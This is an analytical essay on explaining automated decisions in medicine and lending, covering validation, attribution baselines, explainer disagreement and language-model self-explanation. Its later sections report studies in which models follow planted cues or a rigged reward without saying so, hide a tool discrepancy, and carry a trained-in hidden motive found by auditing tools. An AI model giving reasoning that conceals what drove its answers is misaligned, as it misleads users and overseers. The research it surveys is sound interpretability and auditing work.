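A model's accuracy also varies between hospitals far more than a drug's chemistry does. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis alert from Epic, a major supplier of health-record software, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The developer had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. The alert missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it went off during 18% of all stays. The researchers found this by comparing alerts with outcomes, without any explanation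 of the alerts. The finding supports performance testing, but only if hospitals repeat the tests on their own patients.

Such checks have to continue once a system is in use. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments. According to records that Nonalgorithmic describes, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinicians' reviews raised the figure to 84%, which means the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The companies supplying the AI are paid partly from the savings on denials. The numbers don't prove that the clinicians were right each time, but a gap that large gives an examiner good reason to look at individual cases.

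Explanations may also reveal that a model relies on an artefact, a feature of the data that has nothing to do with the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to find COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The networks had an AUC of 0.995 on images from the same sources as the training data, but only 0.70 on images from elsewhere. Heat maps and altered images suggested that the networks were using features such as the text markers that hospitals put on X-rays. Testing at other hospitals had already exposed the failure, but the explanations helped identify its cause, which a developer needs to know to fix it.

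Heat maps can't be trusted to find every artefact. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on models they had built to rely on planted artefacts. The explanations did poorly when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially if the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to an artefact that the model had not used.

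The best argument for looking inside a model is that it can score well on an ordinary performance test while making a dangerous mistake. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) studied the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma were less likely to die, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A model that used this pattern to send asthmatic patients home would endanger them, yet it would score well on the old records. The researchers could see the pattern because they used a readable additive model, an early version of the EBM. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a large collection of decision trees.

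A randomised trial could in principle have revealed the danger, but only by putting patients at risk, so someone should inspect a model before it is tested on patients. This is a reason to give developers and regulators a readable model, or good tools for studying an opaque one. It is a much weaker reason to give doctors an explanation with every output, because the asthma pattern makes sense only to someone who looks at the whole model and knows how hospitals treat these patients.

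### Whether the argument carries over to credit

Testing a model's performance means comparing its predictions with what actually happened. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient had a disease, whatever the software predicted, although it may never do a biopsy on someone whose scan looked clear. A lender finds out whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a loan and the lender approves 80,000, of whom 5% default, just as its model predicted. It refuses the other 20,000 because the model puts their average risk of default at 40%. The lender can't check that 40% because it has no repayment records for the people it refused. If the true figure is 15%, it has turned away 17,000 people who would have repaid, even though the model's predictions match all the repayment records it has.

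Lenders can try to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid by looking at approved applicants with similar files. But if the model alone decides, and refuses everyone above a certain predicted risk, no approved applicant has a risk score as high as those refused. The lender then has to assume that the pattern among lower-risk applicants continues among higher-risk ones, which is part of what the test was meant to check. Lenders can also check how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though this leaves out anyone whom every lender refused.

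A more reliable method is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. If the lender in the example did this for 400 of them and the model was right, about 160 would default, and the lender would know the true rate to within about five percentage points. If the true rate was 15%, only about 60 would default, and the model's error would be obvious. A regulator could require such experiments, much as drug regulators require trials. But the lender would lose money on them, and some borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't repay. The sample would also reveal little about small groups, since a group that made up 2% of those refused would get only about eight of the loans.

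Even complete evidence about a model's performance would not address many of the aims of credit law. A model's predictions of default may be accurate partly because some of its inputs act as proxies for race. A model that is accurate overall may also reject an applicant because their file contains a stranger's debts. An adverse action notice is supposed to discourage the use of such proxies and help the applicant correct such errors. An accuracy figure does neither, and Regulation B no longer has an effects test to catch the proxies.

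The comparison with drugs works best where the person affected mainly wants the system to be right. A patient usually does, and can benefit from a correct diagnosis without knowing how the software reached it. A refused applicant needs to know the true reasons in order to choose between challenging the lender and changing something before applying again. Credit regulators could still apply the medical standard of proof to the explainer. Just as a device maker has to show that its device does what it claims, a lender would have to show on a large number of its own cases that the explainer's reasons match what its model did before using it.

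## Whether feature-based explanations name the real reasons

A lender can't show that its explainer's reasons match what its model did until someone decides what counts as a match. This is hard for feature attributions, which assign each item in the file a share of the responsibility for the decision, even when the lender is honest and the file is a simple table of numbers. The shares depend on the baseline the file is compared with, and different explainers often rank the same items differently.

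### One refusal, three baselines

In the earlier loan example, the refused applicant had high card balances and a short credit history, and the baseline was an applicant with neither problem. But the lender also approves applicants with just one of these problems, and it could use such an applicant as the baseline instead.

If the explanation method compares the applicant with someone who also has a short history, the two differ only in their balances, so the method attributes all 25 points of the difference to balances and none to history. If it compares the applicant with someone who also has high balances, it attributes the whole difference to history.

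| Approved applicant used as the baseline | Baseline risk | Share of history | Share of balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | 20 | 15 |
| Short history only | 15% | 0 | 25 |
| High balances only | 10% | 30 | 0 |

Averaging over a population still requires choosing which population to use. Suppose the baseline is everyone the lender approves, of whom 60% have neither problem, 20% have only a short history and 20% have only high balances. History then gets 18 points on average and balances get 14. If the lender attracts more people who are new to credit, and the proportions become 50%, 40% and 10%, history gets 13 points and balances get 17.5. The main reason given for the refusal changes from short history to high balances, although the model and the applicant's file are the same.

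The right baseline depends on what the explanation is for, and no fact about the decision model can settle it. The model is a rule that assigns a risk to each applicant's file, and the four cases in the loan example describe that rule completely. All three sets of shares follow correctly from those cases. They differ because each is the answer to a different question, such as why the lender refused this applicant rather than someone with neither problem, or why it refused this applicant rather than someone else who is new to credit.

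*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* shows the same effect in a more realistic simulation of a lender that refuses the riskiest 20% of applicants. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available credit. The delinquency was the main problem when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of barely approved applicants. But when the comparison group was barely approved applicants with more similar delinquency histories, the main problem became revolving credit, because that group used only 27% of their credit on average. A rule requiring lenders to compare refused applicants with barely approved ones would therefore not have determined which problem to report as the main one, since both groups fit that description.

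### How often explainers disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the numbers, because the methods use different scales, but they worried when two methods listed different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

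The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that used gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an input changes. One dataset covered 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each, and another covered criminal defendants with seven inputs each. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, meaning that inputs ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, perhaps because it had more inputs to rank. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

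The four gradient methods formed two pairs, with close agreement within each pair but not between them. One pair measures only the effect of small changes to the applicant's values. The other also accounts for the size of those values or their distance from a baseline. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things.

Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

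Later studies of credit data found partial agreement between explanation methods. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME had eight of their top ten inputs in common, but ranked only 20 of the 28 pairs among those eight in the same order. Home ownership came first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. Changing the decision model made less difference than changing the explainer. Under SHAP, pairs of models from a set of five had an average of 8.6 of their top ten inputs in common. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that three versions of SHAP gave the same top ten inputs on the German credit data, while LIME's top ten included only six of them.

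*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used only SHAP but varied the model, with data on credit card defaults in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs tended to keep their ranks, while those in the middle often moved a lot. The paper warns lenders to take extra care before naming an unstable input in an adverse action notice, even if it ranks near the top. A lender that uses only one explainer can probably trust the dominant inputs more than those that barely rank high enough to appear in the notice.

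These three later studies ranked inputs across whole datasets, so they don't show how many individual letters would change. None of the studies shows which method was wrong. Agreement between methods wouldn't prove them right, because versions of SHAP are built on the same calculation and can share a badly chosen baseline.

### Whether the shares show what to change

An applicant who is told that card utilisation (the proportion of available credit in use) was the main reason for a refusal will probably try to lower it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that one cannot in general tell from the share of a decision attributed to an input whether changing that input would help.

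Their theorem covers any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method assigns shares that add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output for the baseline. When a model adds up a separate formula for each input, a linear method gives each input the share it would get if its formula were the whole model. SHAP and the Wells Fargo method have both properties.

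Suppose two models use only credit utilisation. Everyone in the baseline population uses 10% of their credit, and the applicant uses 50%.

| Card utilisation | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the baseline) | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 18% | 22% |
| 50% (the applicant) | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 22% | 18% |

Because the method is complete, utilisation must get 15 points under both models. But cutting utilisation to 40% would lower the applicant's risk under model A and raise it under model B. Someone who saw only the 15 points could not tell which model the lender was using.

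The proof generalises this example. Start with any behaviour near the applicant, such as a risk that rises with utilisation. Then change the model's output only for cases far from the applicant, where some of the baseline population lies, until utilisation gets whatever share one likes. Linearity means that this also works when there are other inputs, because the model can be one that ignores them. Now do the same for the opposite behaviour, aiming for the same share. Any rule for interpreting the shares has to give the same answer for both models. If it answers "rising" with probability *p*, it is right about one model with probability *p* and about the other with probability 1 − *p*. In the language of medical tests,

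$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

where sensitivity is how reliably the rule detects a behaviour that is present and specificity is how reliably it rules out one that is absent. A perfect rule would score 2, and tossing a coin scores 1.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary smoothly around the applicant's value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range in question. It also assumes a type of model flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Decision trees don't meet it exactly, because they produce steps instead of slopes, but a set of trees could still reproduce both columns of the table.

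This worst-case result proves that misleading models exist, but it doesn't show that lenders' models usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For one family of very simple curves, they prove that the share has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five public tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and changed each input by up to 10% of its range to see how the network actually responded. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all of the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better but failed in many cases, and there was no way to know in advance which method would work.

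A lender can reduce the problem by requiring that the predicted risk never falls as utilisation rises, which rules out model B. But this rule would still allow a model in which the predicted risk is 20% everywhere between 40% and 60% utilisation. Utilisation would again get 15 points, and the applicant would gain nothing from a modest reduction.

The 15 points still correctly measure how far utilisation separates the applicant from the baseline. A notice is accurate if it claims only that, but treating the points as advice is a mistake. The theorem also doesn't rule out every method. In a model that just adds up weighted inputs, the shares do show what a change would achieve. A gradient is also reliable for a small enough change.

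For larger changes, the lender can simply run the model on altered files. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that *n* runs at random points can detect whether the output depends on one input with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

without ever raising a false alarm. Here δ is how far the input may move, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. If the input may move by 0.05, a change of 0.01 in the output matters and the slope never exceeds 1, five runs detect a dependence 92% of the time. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. By comparison, the Shapley calculation in the credit simulation takes 3,200 runs for each applicant, or 64 for each of 50 reference cases, and doesn't answer the question. Checking one particular reduction, like checking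 any counterfactual, takes a single run.

### What happens when the lender retrains its model

Lenders retrain their models as new data comes in, and training often involves some randomness. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one version of the model may rely mostly on the first and the next version mostly on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete. By "faithful" they mean that the ranking puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking is the same for every retrained version, and a complete one has no ties. (This has nothing to do with the shares adding up, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by "complete".)

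The proof takes four lines, and the researchers also checked it by computer. Suppose one version of a model relies more on salary and another relies more on bonuses. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, say salary. A stable ranking must then put salary first for both versions, but a faithful ranking of the second version would put bonuses first.

The only assumption is that two such versions exist, and correlation between inputs doesn't guarantee that. Rankings tend to flip when two inputs are closely correlated and about equally important. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, three pairs of inputs were correlated, but their rankings were stable because one input in each pair clearly mattered more. In the German credit data, the applicant's type of job and whether they owned a telephone swapped places in the ranking 40% of the time across five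 versions of the model.

One simulation used 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonuses and overtime. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would get a different main reason depending on which of 25 versions of the model the lender used. The correlation between the income inputs was 0.7. But in another example in the same paper, no reasons changed at correlations between 0.5 and 0.7, and 28% changed at 0.9. The 43.2% figure therefore reflects the setup of that simulation more than lending in general.

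Caraker and colleagues consider a notice a compliance risk if it depends on randomness in training. This seems overstated, because American law requires only reasons that are true of the version of the model that refused the applicant. Under the theorem, a ranking can be faithful and complete if it doesn't have to be stable. Instability does matter to someone who spends a year working on the stated reason, then applies again and is assessed by a new version.

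The theorem also takes the attributions as given. A ranking counts as faithful if it matches the attribution method's own figures, even if those figures came from a badly chosen baseline.

The paper's remedy is to train many versions of the model, average their attributions and report a tie when two inputs can't be separated. To keep the risk of putting a pair in the wrong order down to 5%, the number of versions has to be about

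$$M=2.71\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where Δ is the average gap between the two inputs' attributions and σ is how much that gap varies from version to version. If σ is twice Δ, 11 versions are enough. If it is ten times Δ, the lender needs 271. In the simulation of loan applications, averaging made every applicant's main reason stable, with ties between kinds of income in 12.3% of cases.

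Averaging explanations across versions of a model suits a researcher who wants to know which inputs generally matter, but not a lender writing a refusal letter, because the average mostly describes models that didn't make the decision. The clearest example is the lasso, a regression method that keeps one of a group of correlated inputs and drops the rest. If the lender's version kept salary but half of the other versions kept bonuses, the averaged explanation would include the applicant's bonuses as a reason for the refusal, even though the lender's model never used them.

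A lender can also turn off random sampling in training so that the same data always produces the same model, but this only helps until the data changes. When Caraker and colleagues trained models without random sampling on different 80% subsets of one dataset, 45 pairs of inputs were still unstable.

### Disagreement without error

Two explainers can give different results without either being wrong, as the Shapley calculation and LIME do in the loan example. A common test of faithfulness, called infidelity, is to change the applicant's file and compare the actual fall in risk with the fall the shares predict.

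| Change to the refused applicant's file | Actual fall in risk | Fall predicted by the Shapley shares | Fall predicted by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer history | 30 points | 20 | 30 |
| Lower balances | 25 points | 15 | 25 |
| Both | 35 points | 35 | 55 |

LIME gets a perfect score if the test changes one item at a time, and the Shapley shares get one if it changes both together. The refused applicant would probably prefer the first version of the test, since either change alone would have led to approval. An examiner who wants to account for the whole difference between the applicant and someone with neither problem would prefer the second.

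Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreements between tests of faithfulness are of this kind. After settling what the explanation claims, a test's designer still has to choose which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine the results. They apply this to the Wells Fargo procedure, which in effect scores a set of reasons by its average contribution to the gap between the refused applicant and approved ones. The format of the notice, the rules on its content and the purposes of the law justify some of the procedure's choices, but neither they nor the procedure's mathematical properties can settle the rest.

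A lender might also ask how much an item adds to what the rest of the file already shows about the risk of default. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* gives the example of two entries that record the same delinquency. Neither adds anything once the lender knows the other, even though the delinquency does predict default. The paper states that this measure does not supply reasons for a refusal, because a notice has to explain the score that the model gave, which an accurate account of the risk may not do.

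This defence of disagreement is largely right, but if two explanations differ because they answer different questions, lenders should tell the reader which question the letter answers, which American lenders don't have to do.

Some disagreement is also sampling error. Caraker and colleagues ran a version of SHAP 20 times on an unchanged neural network, each time with a different random sample of 50 cases as the baseline. The order of the two inputs was unstable in 11% of pairs. With samples of 200 cases, the figure fell to 4%, so a lender can mostly solve this problem by paying for more computing.

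### Grouping inputs and training for agreement

Grouping correlated inputs before calculating the shares removes much of the instability. If a letter gives "income" as the reason, that reason stays the same when a new version of the model shifts weight from salary to bonuses. Grouping also keeps the explainer from creating files that no applicant could have. Utilisation is the balance divided by the credit limit, so changing the balance alone would create such a file. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* therefore always changes balance, limit and utilisation together. The lender has to calculate the group's share directly, because adding up its members' shares generally gives a different figure.

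Grouping inputs makes the stated reason vaguer, and it doesn't stop the reason from depending on the baseline. The simulation in which the main reason changed from delinquency to revolving credit used inputs that were already grouped.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the decision model so that explainers agree about it more often. This could help if it produces a simpler model that every explainer describes correctly. But it could also produce a model on which two explainers make the same mistake, and the lender would no longer have their disagreement as a warning sign.

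### What a fixed baseline would cure

If a regulator specified one baseline, all lenders would answer the same question, and an examiner with access to the model could repeat the calculation and expect the same result. A fixed baseline would also remove one way for a dishonest lender to pick convenient reasons. Bordt and colleagues consider this kind of manipulation the central danger of separate explanations.

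The rule would have to be very detailed. "Applicants who barely passed" does not specify how close to the pass mark they must be, how many the lender should use, or whether they should resemble the refused applicant. In the credit simulation, that last choice alone changed the main reason given for the refusal.

Even a detailed rule would give different results at different lenders. Two lenders could use the same model and refuse the same person, but if one had more customers who were new to credit, its letter might list card balances first while the other's listed credit history first. A national reference group would avoid this, but it would include some people a given lender would also refuse, and comparing an applicant with them doesn't explain the refusal.

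Even with a fixed baseline, the applicant could not use the shares assigned to each feature to decide what to change, because Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to any baseline that includes people sufficiently unlike the applicant. The main reason could still change when the lender retrained its model.

If a notice is meant to help people get approved next time, barely approved applicants are the most sensible baseline, because the shares then describe what separates the applicant from approval. An average over all applicants includes people the lender refused and people who passed easily. The choice of baseline matters most when the letter has to rank its reasons, but some of the most useful facts about a refusal need no ranking. In the loan example, lower balances alone would have led to approval, and that is true whichever baseline the regulator picks.

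## Whether language models can explain decisions

A fixed baseline would determine which numbers a refusal letter is based on, but the lender still has to put them into words and can use a language model to do so. A language model can also make the decision itself, and then there may be no numbers to start from. How far people can trust the model's explanation depends largely on what they can check it against.

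### Prose written from attributions

Prose based on a table of attributions is the easiest kind to check, because the table contains the right answers. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, a language model reads the text and extracts each mentioned input's importance rank, its value, and whether it counted for or against. The system compares these with the table and sends corrections for every mismatch to the model that wrote the text.

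In the earlier loan example, a short credit history got 20 points and high card balances got 15. A letter that listed the balances first would get the ranks wrong, and one that said the balances helped the applicant would get their sign wrong.

A particular worry is that language models may reverse the sign of an attribution they treat as counterintuitive, as *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* notes. Suppose a lender's model assigns more risk to higher incomes because high earners in its data took out larger loans. In most writing about credit, a high income is a good thing, so a language model could easily write that the applicant's income had helped. American lenders have to report even counterintuitive reasons like this one.

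The text may also contain reasons that were never in the table, such as the protected attributes in the prompts of *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. If a letter cited the applicant's age in this way, the lender would be admitting to discrimination that may not have happened. The simplest precaution is to leave such attributes out of the prompt. These attributes could also affect the tone, since two letters can give the same correct reasons but only one may sound encouraging.

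*NEURON* (2026) is a system that explains clinical predictions. Over 30 runs, its narratives covered 94% of the total attribution and mentioned essentially the same factors each time. They scored 0.81 on a set of human-centred criteria, compared with 0.56 for the raw attributions. The missing 6% hardly matters if it is spread over minor factors, but it would matter if it included a principal reason for refusing a loan. Coverage also does not measure whether a narrative gets the direction of each factor right.

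Lenders can catch most of these errors before a letter goes out, or avoid them by attaching a fixed sentence to each factor. But checking the prose against the table only shows that it reports the attributions faithfully. If the lender chose a poor baseline, even a faithful narrative will repeat the flawed attributions.

### A model's account of its own decision

When a language model makes the decision, there is no table to compare its reasons with. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) got round this by adding a known influence to the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reasoned step by step before answering multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy across 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points, so the models were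 clearly following these cues. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the cue.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added one of six kinds of hint to each question, such as a professor's opinion. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The equivalent in lending would be a model that refuses a loan because the file contains a note from a branch manager who dislikes the applicant, but gives a plausible explanation based on card balances.

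Newer models can do the same thing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after giving it a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the researchers note that its behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

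A refused applicant often wants to know whether some change would have led to a different answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) put such questions to language models in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in all ten. But when asked whether the statement would change their answer, both models said no.

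Zeng and colleagues compared 18 models on questions about their own behaviour. They measured how much better each model did than a simple rule, such as always predicting that an edit won't change its answer. Raw accuracy can mislead because that rule is right 95% of the time for a model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits. The models had limited skill, and some smaller models were better than several stronger ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answer. For one task, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use at least one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of its five samples did.

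If a lender's model writes that lower balances would have led to approval, the lender should check by running the file again with lower balances. It would need to do this several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit these models, partly because they treat a single output as definitive. Suppose a model refuses a file on 60% of runs, but on only 20% when the balances are lower. The balances clearly matter, but the refusal was also partly due to chance, which the applicant couldn't learn from a list of factors in the file.

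Asking for reasons can also make the model's answers less accurate, according to *From Plausible to Actionable*. A lender that tested its model without asking for explanations, then required them with every decision, would be using an untested procedure.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a proper investigation, in which an AI investigator finds a surprising behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and samples many new responses to each version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30, which showed that the names had caused it. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a lender could probably afford one whenever an applicant disputed a refusal.

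The team also used the results to train models to explain themselves. Models trained to predict, yes or no, whether an edit would change their behaviour improved a lot, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same transcript. Training them to write explanations worked less well. A large model became better at saying whether a planted cue had determined its answer, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%, but a small one did not improve. For other behaviours, the researchers gave the written explanations to separate models and asked them to predict what the first model would do. The explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Refusal letters could have the same problem, since they also have to be specific.

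### Describing what happens inside a model

When a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. If another system could describe these in plain words, a lender would not have to rely on the model's own explanation of its decision.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with a pair of models that both start as copies of the one under study. The first, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a short text. The second, *R*, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

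$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in text and one that reconstructs the activation from that text. The reconstruction can be accurate only if the text carries information about the activation, so the models can learn without anyone supplying correct descriptions.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

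But the texts also contain many false statements, such as quotations that were not in the input, and further training didn't make these much less common. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies a reason, which is that the reconstruction test checks whether a text contains enough to recover the activation and does not penalise false additions that leave the reconstruction unchanged. In principle, a description of a loan refusal could give the true reason along with two invented ones and still receive a perfect score.

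Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested them on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals.

An oracle is more reliable if it is allowed not to answer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked theirs for the secret word ten times in each case and kept an answer only if it came up at least eight times. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases still had an answer. That may suit an investigator looking for leads, but a lender can't tell four out of five refused applicants that it has no reliable reason to give them.

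Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't help. Listing the possible answers in advance and having the oracle score each one worked best. A lender could list possible reasons for refusing a loan, but the real reason might not be on the list.

The most serious problem is that these tools describe what a model represents, whereas a refusal letter has to give the factors the decision depended on. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. They gave it activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or an older tool that breaks activations into labelled features. None of the three made its predictions better than reading the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of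 the prompt and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's text stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Better tools for describing a model's activations may not explain its decisions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false statements in such descriptions, but their improved autoencoder was no better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. If so, a description of a lending model's activations might show that the model had represented the applicant's card balances, but not whether it would have approved the loan without them.

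### What separation costs

Both the autoencoders and the oracles start from copies of the model they describe. A regulator that wanted independent explanations might prefer an explainer built from a different model, and several studies have measured the drawbacks of using one.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed the hints. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict these changes, and trained Llama-3.1-8B, a similarly sized model from another company, on the same data. They also had both models predict what would happen if activations from one sentence, such as "Rome is the capital of", replaced those from another, such as "Paris is the capital of". In a third test, models trained to explain described which inputs would activate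 parts of Llama-3.1-8B.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had explainers answer factual questions, such as which sport an athlete plays, from Llama's activations.

| Task | Explainer built from the same model | Explainer built from a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of removing a hint | 83% | 58% |
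| Predict the effect of swapping activations | 64% | 54% |
| Describe activations (100 is perfect) | 50 | 34 |
| Name an athlete's sport from activations | 84% | 20% |

An explainer's similarity to the decision model mattered more than its size. The different model in the third row, Llama-3.1-70B, is almost nine times as large as the model it was describing, but it scored 34 with extra training to align the two models' activations and only 13 without it. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the model under study, did almost as well as the model itself.

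*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage isn't evidence of introspection. A copy already uses the same internal format as the original, whereas a different model has to learn to translate it. That is encouraging for regulators, because an outside auditor with a copy of the decision model could build an equally good explainer. Explanations are worse when the auditor has to use an unrelated model.

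Even a copy may reveal less to an auditor than it seems to. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that Llama answered the factual questions just as well on average from the input text alone, without activations. When the explainer had knowledge that the model under study lacked, it used that knowledge to make up answers. An explainer reading a lending model's activations might likewise recover the contents of the applicant's file and give the reasons that it would itself associate with a refusal.

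The advantage also seems to depend on the question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, then had them predict the effects of prompt edits. For each model, the other predicted these effects as well as the model itself did. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent sign that their training gave models special access to their own decision processes. By contrast, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained to explain itself can describe its current behaviour better than the fixed answers it learned from do, even after that behaviour has changed. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

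For refusal letters, the most important questions are about the model's behaviour, such as whether lower balances would have led to approval. Separating the explainer from the decision model seems to cause little difficulty here, and an examiner who can rerun the decision model doesn't need an explainer to predict the answer. Separation is much harder when the explainer has to read the model's activations. A lender that rents a language model over the internet usually can't see these, so the model's supplier would have to build the explainer or give someone else a copy of the model.

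Keeping such an explainer up to date could also be expensive. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that each one is trained for a specific model, and training a new one for every customised copy would cost more than the audit. An old explainer may still be of some use, since the oracles that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built recovered hidden information from customised copies without further training.

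### Decisions made by agents

Explaining an agent's decision means identifying which of its model calls, searches and tool calls mattered, and a log of the steps is not enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model used the tool, then reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a second method of tracing its calculations supported this. Similarly, a log might show that a lending agent fetched a credit report even though the refusal depended on something else.

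Rerunning the agent can also credit the wrong step, as it does on Mahale's artificial four-step chain, and the arithmetic shows why. Each step produces a 0 or a 1. The first three, including the retrieval at step 2, are coin flips. The tool call at step 4 repeats the retrieval's result nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two steps:

$$y=\tfrac{1}{2}a_2+\tfrac{1}{2}a_4$$

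Suppose the retrieval and the tool call both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. One standard way to measure a step's influence is to redraw it and rerun everything after it with new random choices. Redrawing the retrieval makes both results average 0.5, so the outcome falls by 0.5 on average. Redrawing the first step also reruns the retrieval, so the first step gets the same score.

| Step | What it does | Change with new random choices | Change with the original random choices | Change with later steps held fixed |
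|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Retrieval that largely settles the outcome | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Nothing | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
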